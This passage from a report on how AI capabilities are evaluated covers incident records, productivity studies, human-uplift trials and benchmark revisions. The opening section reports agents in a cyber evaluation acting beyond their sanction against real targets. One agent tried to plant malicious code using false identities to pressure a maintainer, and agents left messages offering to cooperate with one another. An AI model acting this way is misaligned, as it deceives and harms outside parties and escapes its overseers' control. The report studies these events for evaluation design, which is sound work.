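Incident records can reveal actions that an evaluation's designers never expected. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

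In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. It also found that one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and that later agents had used accounts and material it left behind.

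A count of completed steps in a simulated network would miss both the deception and the cooperation, so the evaluation underestimated the range of actions the agents could attempt. It also left out human review, which made success harder, as when a careful reviewer stopped the worst attempt. The failed attempts are evidence that the agents could plan and sustain such activity, but not that they could have deceived a typical reviewer.

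The number of affected runs doesn't reliably show how often this would happen elsewhere. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected (21%), compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But the runs weren't independent, because agents used what earlier agents had left behind. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe it couldn't finish the task within the rules. A capability evaluation isn't designed to measure how often agents tend to do such things under ordinary conditions.

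An evaluator can still use the incident to extend a suite by checking, for each recorded action, whether any existing task requires the same ability. If none does, the evaluator can add a task that tests that ability in a closed environment with simulated people, so nobody outside is at risk. AISI is tightening its control of internet access and adding live monitoring for the same reason.

The discovery depended on luck. General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers after the activity had begun, and staff searched all 122 runs only after that. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. It also mentions recent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, so the problem isn't confined to one organisation's setup.

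Sceptics cite the absence of incidents as evidence that AI cyber capabilities are overstated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release didn't cause a catastrophe. That could mean the benchmarks exaggerate what the models can do to real targets, but it could also mean that safeguards worked, attackers need more time, or nobody has noticed the attacks yet. Records can distinguish these explanations only if they include unsuccessful and blocked attempts.

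### Company records: output before and after AI

Company records cover work done after the point where most coding tests stop. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests (proposed changes to its code) per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used AI tools and when.

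Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier rate. That increase includes the effects of everything that changed at the company, not only AI. The researchers therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If an adopter's output rises from 20 to 30 while the colleagues' output rises from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is $1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25$.

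Their preferred model is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta A_{it} + \gamma \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is developer $i$'s pull requests in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ captures stable differences between developers, and $\lambda_t$ captures changes that affect everyone in a month. $A_{it}$ is 1 in months when the developer uses AI, and $C_{i,t-1}$ is the amount of AI-written code the developer had accumulated by the previous month. At the level of use in April 2026, the model gives an increase of 1.46 times, which is the researchers' main estimate.

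#### Adoption isn't random

Even 1.46 may be too high. Before they started using AI, early adopters already produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers. Comparing developers with their own past removes that difference, but not the effect of anything else that changed when they adopted AI. For example, a developer might start using AI when they join a project with many small, easy changes. Developers may also use AI more because they are having a productive month.

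The estimate also depends on the statistical method. The simplest model gives an average increase of 42% over all the months after adoption, and controlling for calendar months reduces this to 22%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience, because they count much of the sharp rise in early 2026 as a calendar effect. He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output but not about the exact amount.

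The company was also a favourable place to use AI, with no limits on spending and a modern code base in much of the business. Adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12% and not statistically significant. A company with mostly old software is therefore unlikely to match the overall figure.

#### A merge no longer meant the same thing

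The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Adopting AI made little difference to an individual developer's merge rate. Across the company, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly.

The review process changed while these figures stayed stable, so they may not show that quality was stable. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

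Most of the increase would disappear if the evaluator counted only pull requests with a written human comment. Multiplying the monthly averages by the share of pull requests with such a comment gives about eight per developer before the target and nine in April 2026. The other changes may still have been useful, but the conclusion depends heavily on treating a merge as proof of careful acceptance. METR's maintainers examined every patch, so their acceptance rates aren't comparable with this company's merge rate.

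Open-source projects have a similar problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Developers with little or no ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A high merge rate in these records could reflect either good code or inattentive reviewers.

Reversals have the same weakness as security incidents, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change. If people read less of the code, they may find fewer faults. He and colleagues therefore treat the data only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and note that the data don't capture undetected defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain.

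#### From code to software that people use

A merged pull request is not yet a finished product, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers from writing code to releasing software. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who might be using AI undetected, but it makes the comparison more vulnerable to other changes between the years.

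With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved sets of changes to the code) rose by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by 30%. An evaluator who measured only commits would estimate an increase six times as large as the one in releases.

This result complicates the earlier chain of steps, in which omitting a step with a fixed pass rate left the ratio unchanged. Here commits rose to 2.8 times their previous level but releases rose to only 1.3 times, so releases per commit fell by more than half. Pass rates stay fixed only if the people at later steps can handle any amount of work, which they apparently couldn't here.

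Demirer and colleagues model this with a production function in which AI output and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. A simple version with equal weights is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $X$ is the amount of work arriving at a stage, $H$ is the human effort available there, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one replaces the other. They estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. Starting from $X = H = 1$, doubling $X$ raises output by only about 21%, and even an unlimited supply of $X$ raises it by no more than 26%. Those percentages depend on the equal weights, but the limit explains how a huge increase in code can lead to a small increase in releases.

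Commits and releases aren't equal units of work. AI may encourage developers to save changes more often, in which case the rise in commits would overstate the rise in work. Releases may contain more features than before, so 30% more releases could mean more than 30% more useful software.

To find out whether people used the new software, the researchers examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown overall since mid-2025, by different amounts in each marketplace. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the researchers can't tell which from the data. The study doesn't cover software that companies make for large customers or their own staff, which includes much of the work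 coding agents do.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates a much smaller effect for developers in general. The study used a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The 180% estimate from Demirer and colleagues is for people who chose to adopt particular tools. The two studies also cover different tools and measure AI use differently, so the gap between their estimates doesn't show that either is wrong. But a company that gives AI to everyone can't assume it will get the adopters' result, because people who adopt a tool voluntarily may be the ones with the most to gain from it.

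## Testing the omitted steps in trials with people

Company records can show that people produced more after adopting AI, but adopters differ from other people in ways that are hard to correct for. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the system, so any large difference in results between the groups is probably due to the system.

Trials are slow and expensive, so they make sense only when neither expert ratings nor records of past attempts are enough. Ratings aren't enough when success depends on what a person does with the system. An expert can rate a chatbot's medical advice as accurate, but can't tell from the text whether a worried patient would have mentioned the right symptoms. Records don't help if few people have attempted the task, or if those who did had reason to hide it. In its guide to biological safety tests, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body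 for AI developers, similarly distinguishes benchmarks and red-team exercises, which evaluate the model, from controlled studies, which evaluate how much the model changes what people can achieve.

### Designing a trial

The participants should resemble the people the claim is about. A professional who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may notice and ask again, while a beginner may spend a week acting on it. Results from one group are therefore weak evidence about the other.

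The control group should have whatever people would use without the system. If its members may use anything they like, some will probably use other AI tools, and the trial measures what the system adds to the resources people already use. If the researchers ban AI, the trial measures the effect of having AI at all, but a ban is hard to enforce now that search engines place AI summaries above their results. Researchers who study misuse should also switch off the developers' safeguards if their claim is about what the model could do for someone who gets past them.

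The endpoint is the outcome that the researchers compare. Most claims are closest to the final result of a task, but if few people get that far, the trial provides little information. Measuring partial progress provides more, although someone who completes half the steps may never complete the rest. A common compromise is to make the final result the main endpoint and define intermediate steps in advance, so that researchers can't choose the steps that suit their case after seeing the data.

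A trial's length can also change its result. Suppose everyone would take 12 weeks to finish a task without AI and six weeks with it. An eight-week trial would find a large difference in completion rates, and a 12-week trial would find none. Both results would be correct, but researchers would need to record when each person finished to see that AI saves time on a task people could also complete without it.

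For a yes-or-no endpoint, the number of participants needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates that the researchers expect without and with AI. $z_\alpha$ depends on how often they are willing to find an effect that doesn't exist, and $z_\beta$ depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. For a 5% one-sided test with 90% power, $(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2$ is about 8.6. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% then takes about 100 people per group. Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% takes about 2,000 per group, although AI multiplies the success rate by 1.5 in both cases. Trials of difficult tasks end without a clear answer mainly because successes are rare.

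### Novices in a laboratory

Written biology tests do not measure physical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) included it by having 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work at the bench for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous. The main endpoint was completing all three of the tasks that formed the core sequence.

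All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions, send messages or use AI. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group got instructions beyond the goal of each task. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over, so the staff assessing them didn't know who had used AI.

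Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The trial had so little power because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which require about 75 people per group. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual rate, detecting a doubling would take about 350 people per group. The control group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result on the test used. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting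 a doubling of the odds of success.

A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to seven points better, which excludes the gain of about 22 points that the researchers had planned for. This is fairly clear evidence that these models don't turn most novices into competent virologists. But the interval still allows a small gain, which could mean a few extra successes among many attempts.

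#### Looking at partial progress

The AI group did better on the intermediate results. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference is significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but AI may have affected who kept coming, so that comparison is not fully randomised. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

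The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because only people who complete one step attempt the next.

After seeing the results, the team fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence, but the two intervals measure different things. Cubing 1.42 to get an uplift of 2.9 for the core sequence would be a mistake, as the same model gives an estimate of 1.32 for the whole sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

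#### The contrast with written tests

The models in the laboratory trial looked far more useful on written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for practical help with laboratory problems, a leading model of the time outscored 94% of expert virologists. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices this test and seven other sets of written or computer-based tasks, with and without AI models from about the same period as those in the trial. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%.

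Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets. Their interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is for an odds ratio, however, and their adjusted accuracies of about 5% and just over 17% imply an accuracy ratio nearer 3.5. Both figures are well above 1.42. But only ten people took most of the written tests, and the two studies differ in their participants and scoring as well as in whether people had to use their hands, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of physical skill.

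The laboratory trial offers some clues about the cause. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials in a task that required analysing DNA sequences. People in the AI group requested their materials sooner and chose the right ones about as often as the other group. Forty per cent of them never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, although this could be because those who were struggling asked for more help.

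The trial also left factors out, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, hide what they were doing or join the tasks into one continuous project. The 5–7% completion rates are therefore weak evidence of how many novices could complete a whole project, and the true share is probably lower. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

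### Teams planning an attack

An earlier exercise covered planning, which the laboratory trial left out. In the summer of 2023, the research organisation RAND had teams of three play attackers and write plans for a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports that four teams had only the internet, while eight also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

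Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility $B$ and operational feasibility $O$. They discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the researchers combined the two as

$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a viability of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The formula suits a project where sound science can't make up for an unworkable operation.

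Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52 (p = 0.64). The experts judged none of the plans satisfactory. On biological feasibility alone, teams with a model were 0.75 points behind. Including operational feasibility therefore narrowed the gap, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Team membership affected scores more than access to a model did. RAND added three teams with unusual mixes of experience to one of the scenarios, all with access to a model. The five teams with a model in that scenario scored from 1.25 to 5.24. The highest-scoring team had experience getting around safeguards, but judging by its chat logs, this didn't seem to help. Its plan also did not go through the discussion that had lowered other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. If teams usually vary as much as the 12 in the main comparison did, detecting a half-point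 benefit with 90% power would take about 50 teams in each group.

One of the models also refused many requests, so the exercise tested its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Walsh (2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) argued that the results of this and a similar study weren't conclusive and were most useful for designing better studies. The models are now over three years old, so the finding that they didn't help is no evidence about current models.

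### Members of the public asking for medical advice

In the medical trial, unlike the others, the researchers gave the models and the people exactly the same cases. Bean, Payne and colleagues published it as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

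The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
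|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. An evaluator who tested only the models would have expected the chatbots to help a great deal.

#### Where the exchange failed

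In the conversation logs, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. People often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

The larger drop in accuracy came after the chatbot answered. Fewer than 34.5% of people named a relevant condition, so about half or more of those whose chatbot had mentioned one left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions on people's final lists, 38.7% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

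The models caused some of the failures. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

#### Cheaper substitutes didn't predict the result

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. They picked 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. The models' scores were largely unrelated to their users' results. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

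They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their choices were also too consistent, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients was only weakly related to how hard it was for people in choosing a course of action, and not related at all in naming conditions. Evaluators who rely on simulated users, as τ-Bench does for its airline customers, should check a sample of their results against results from real users.

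The participants were reading about an illness they did not have. Someone in pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether users will benefit.

### Experienced developers working on their own projects

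The 19% slowdown that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers couldn't distort the comparison. METR measured how long each task took. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%.

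The coding suites of the time did not show a slowdown because they didn't measure how long the work takes someone who already knows the code. Based on METR's patch reviews, one explanation may be that code can pass its tests and still need a lot of work before a project can use it.

#### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to online posts that present the 18% as an established productivity gain. METR considers the data only very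 weak evidence about the size of any speedup.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have been randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer wrote that they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

The size of the resulting error depends on how many such tasks are missing. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The true saving is 26%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is 20%, and if the developer withholds all 40, it is 10%.

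Other problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it was. Some developers ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand.

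METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweights the data to account for the missing tasks and people, and finds a speedup of about 20%. Its author chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't offer the result as a best guess.

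Each remedy has a drawback. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and tasks that developers don't choose. Assigning the tasks would stop developers from withholding ones they dislike, but would be less realistic than letting them work on their own projects. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce the incentive to withhold tasks, but would deter even more people from taking part and require a larger sample.

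Time per task also leaves out the work of people who deal with the code afterwards. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records of 22,000 developers kept by the company Faros AI. In May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent on review, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. AI may not be the only cause, since these records don't come from a trial. But they suggest that a trial measuring a team's total time could show a smaller benefit than one that times each developer alone.

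### What the trials added to the test scores

| Trial | Score without people | People with AI | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | A leading model outscored 94% of experts on a written virology test | 5.2% completed the core sequence | 6.6% |
| Attack planning | None reported | Viability of 3.30 out of 9 | 3.52 |
| Medical advice | 94.9% named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Higher than with AI |
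| Software, early 2025 | An agent passed the tests on 38% of 18 issues from the trial | Tasks took 19% longer | Baseline |

People did not do significantly better with AI on the main measure in any of the four trials, although the models had done well on related tests in at least two of the fields. The trials don't justify discounting every test score by a standard amount, because the results for laboratory work and planning are too imprecise and the later software data suggest a benefit.

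The medical trial is the most informative of the four because it also tested the models alone on the same cases and kept the conversations. Researchers can therefore attribute part of the loss to what people told the chatbot and part to what they did with the reply, and a developer could work on either. The laboratory trial has logs but no score for a model working alone, since a chatbot can't do physical lab work. RAND had logs but didn't ask the models to write plans by themselves. Where a model can attempt the task alone, adding that condition takes little work compared with recruiting people.

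A trial with people can also reveal uplift that they are failing to get. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI did better than novices without it but often worse than the best model did alone. The novices' score is the right one for a claim about what ordinary users achieve today, but it is probably too low for a claim about what a determined person might achieve after learning to use the tools well.

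### Results that are out of date on publication

The main objection to trials is that newer models replace the ones tested before the results come out. The medical trial collected its data between August and October 2024 and was published in February 2026. The laboratory trial was published sooner, about six months after its last session, but one of its models, GPT-5, only became available in the seventh of its eight weeks. METR's returning developers went from an estimated 19% slowdown to an estimated 18% speedup within about a year. Although the second estimate has flaws, the first is probably wrong for current tools.

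The objection applies most strongly to trials that found no benefit, because a more capable model might help where an older one didn't. If a model helped people in 2025, a more capable one will probably help them at least as much, provided it is as willing to answer and as easy to use. A regulator should therefore give more weight to an old trial that found uplift than to one that found none. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and people's skill in using them are all improving.

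Some trial results don't depend on the model. The control group in the laboratory trial showed how rarely novices succeed with the internet alone. That rate will change slowly, so the next team can use it to choose a sample size or an easier endpoint. The forecasters had expected nearly twice as many completions in the control group as there were, so a new trial based on expert opinion alone might well have overestimated the rate again.

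Evaluators can also reuse the logs by giving a new model the questions on which the old models failed, which takes days, while a new trial takes months. These would include the requests that led to the wrong materials in the laboratory trial and the incomplete first messages in the medical trial, to see whether a newer chatbot asks about the missing symptoms. If the new model fails in the same way, there is little reason to expect a different result from a new trial. If it succeeds, the old trial no longer shows what holds people back, and a new one is worth running. Replaying the logs can't show whether people would follow the better advice, and most of the loss in the medical trial occurred at that step.

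## Releasing an extended suite and comparing it with the old one

Extending a suite changes the questions as well as the model being tested, whereas replaying old logs with a new model changes only the model. If a model scores higher on the extended suite, readers can't tell whether the model is better or the tasks suit it more, unless evaluators have run some models on both versions.

### The procedure

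1. *Save the old version.* Keep its tasks, graders, software and settings, so that anyone can run it again.
2. *Choose the new tasks by a written rule.* Set the rule before any model attempts them, or the choice may favour tasks with surprising results.
3. *Run the same models on both versions.* Include weak and strong models, because a change can raise the scores of one group and lower those of the other. If the software changes as well, run the old tasks on the new software too.
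4. *Keep some tasks in both versions and score them separately.* If a faulty task needs repair, count the repaired version as a new task.
5. *Report old and new scores together.* Give the uncertainty of each, and say which conclusions changed.
6. *Publish what is still missing.* A bigger suite can leave out the same factors as a smaller one.

### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR followed most of these steps in January 2026, when it replaced the suite it uses to measure time horizons with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks, changing the definition of 27, the human time of 13, and both for another 13. The revised and removed tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let agents score without doing the work.

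These changes leave 102 of the original tasks untouched, and those make up less than half of the new suite. METR did not report separate horizons for those 102 in its announcement, but it published the data for both versions, so others can calculate them.

The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more also rose from 14 to 31, or from 8% of the suite to 14%. All 73 added tasks came from HCAST, which already supplied most of the suite. They made the suite harder and its estimates more precise, but didn't add omitted factors such as collaboration.

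METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models in its old dataset. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major software changes, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The main results were as follows:

| Estimate | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
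| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose by 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is a small change compared with either estimate's interval. Precision improved more, as the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

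The seven models with scores on both suites in METR's announcement also stayed in the same order. But the gaps between them changed. Claude Opus 4.5's score was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one.

The recent growth rate changed more than the ranking did. Estimates for old models fell and estimates for newer ones rose, which made progress since 2023 look faster. Going from five hours to a working month is about five doublings, which would take about 27 months at the old estimate of the post-2023 rate and under 22 at the new one. METR thinks the change is probably because the new tasks, which it added without a strict selection rule, have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

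The identical figure of 196 days is weaker evidence that the suites agree than it seems, because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trends use the same scores for the earliest models. Most new estimates fall within the old intervals, but this is also weak evidence, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites have many tasks in common.

#### Separating the tasks from the software

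METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To find out how much this mattered, it ran three models on both suites with both programs. The horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
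| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching from Vivaria to Inspect made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old suite and raised it by 3% on the new one. Some of this difference is probably noise between runs, although METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with Vivaria on the old tasks. An evaluator who used only one suite would have drawn a firmer conclusion about the software than the data support.

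METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with Inspect as well, and got 270 minutes. Its overall change is then

$$\frac{320}{289} = \frac{270}{289} \times \frac{320}{270} \approx 0.93 \times 1.19$$

so the new software went with a fall of about 7%, and the new tasks with a rise of about 19%.

### The March correction

On 3 March 2026, METR changed its horizons again without changing a task or rerunning a model. It had found a mistake in the way it fitted each model's success curve. The procedure chose the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that maximised

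$$C\,\ell(h,\beta) - \beta^2$$

where $\ell$ measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term penalises steep curves. With $C$ set to 10, the penalty was strong enough to make the curves too shallow. METR raised $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

A curve that is too shallow exaggerates the horizon of a strong model. Imagine a model that passes 70% of four-hour tasks, on a suite with few longer ones. The curve has to extend beyond most of the data to reach 50%, at

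$$h = 4 \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta} \text{ hours}$$

A slope of 0.8 gives a horizon of 11.5 hours, and a slope of 1 gives 9.3 hours, 19% less. For a weak model that fails most of the suite, a shallow curve tends to make the horizon too short instead.

METR reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models' horizons less, so it should make recent growth look slightly slower. The January figures, including the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction. Comparing the original 289 minutes with a corrected figure would mix changes in the tasks, the software and the curve fitting. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the corrected analysis to the saved results from both suites.

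Other modelling choices matter about as much. METR tried several reasonable alternatives to its curve and found that they lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. It still considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested a different weakness: METR treats the human time for each task as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger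 people to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

### The test environment as a variable

METR's software change had modest effects, but a test environment can matter more than the model's settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions, and it scores models against a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day.

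The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes long conversations, a process called compaction.

The headline pair also mixes two levels of reasoning effort, since 62.7% is from the highest setting and 99.9% from a lower one. Comparing the same settings gives:

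| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The model scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort, and it cost less to run. Reasoning effort also affected performance far more under the Standard harness, so a study of that effect would reach different conclusions depending on the harness.

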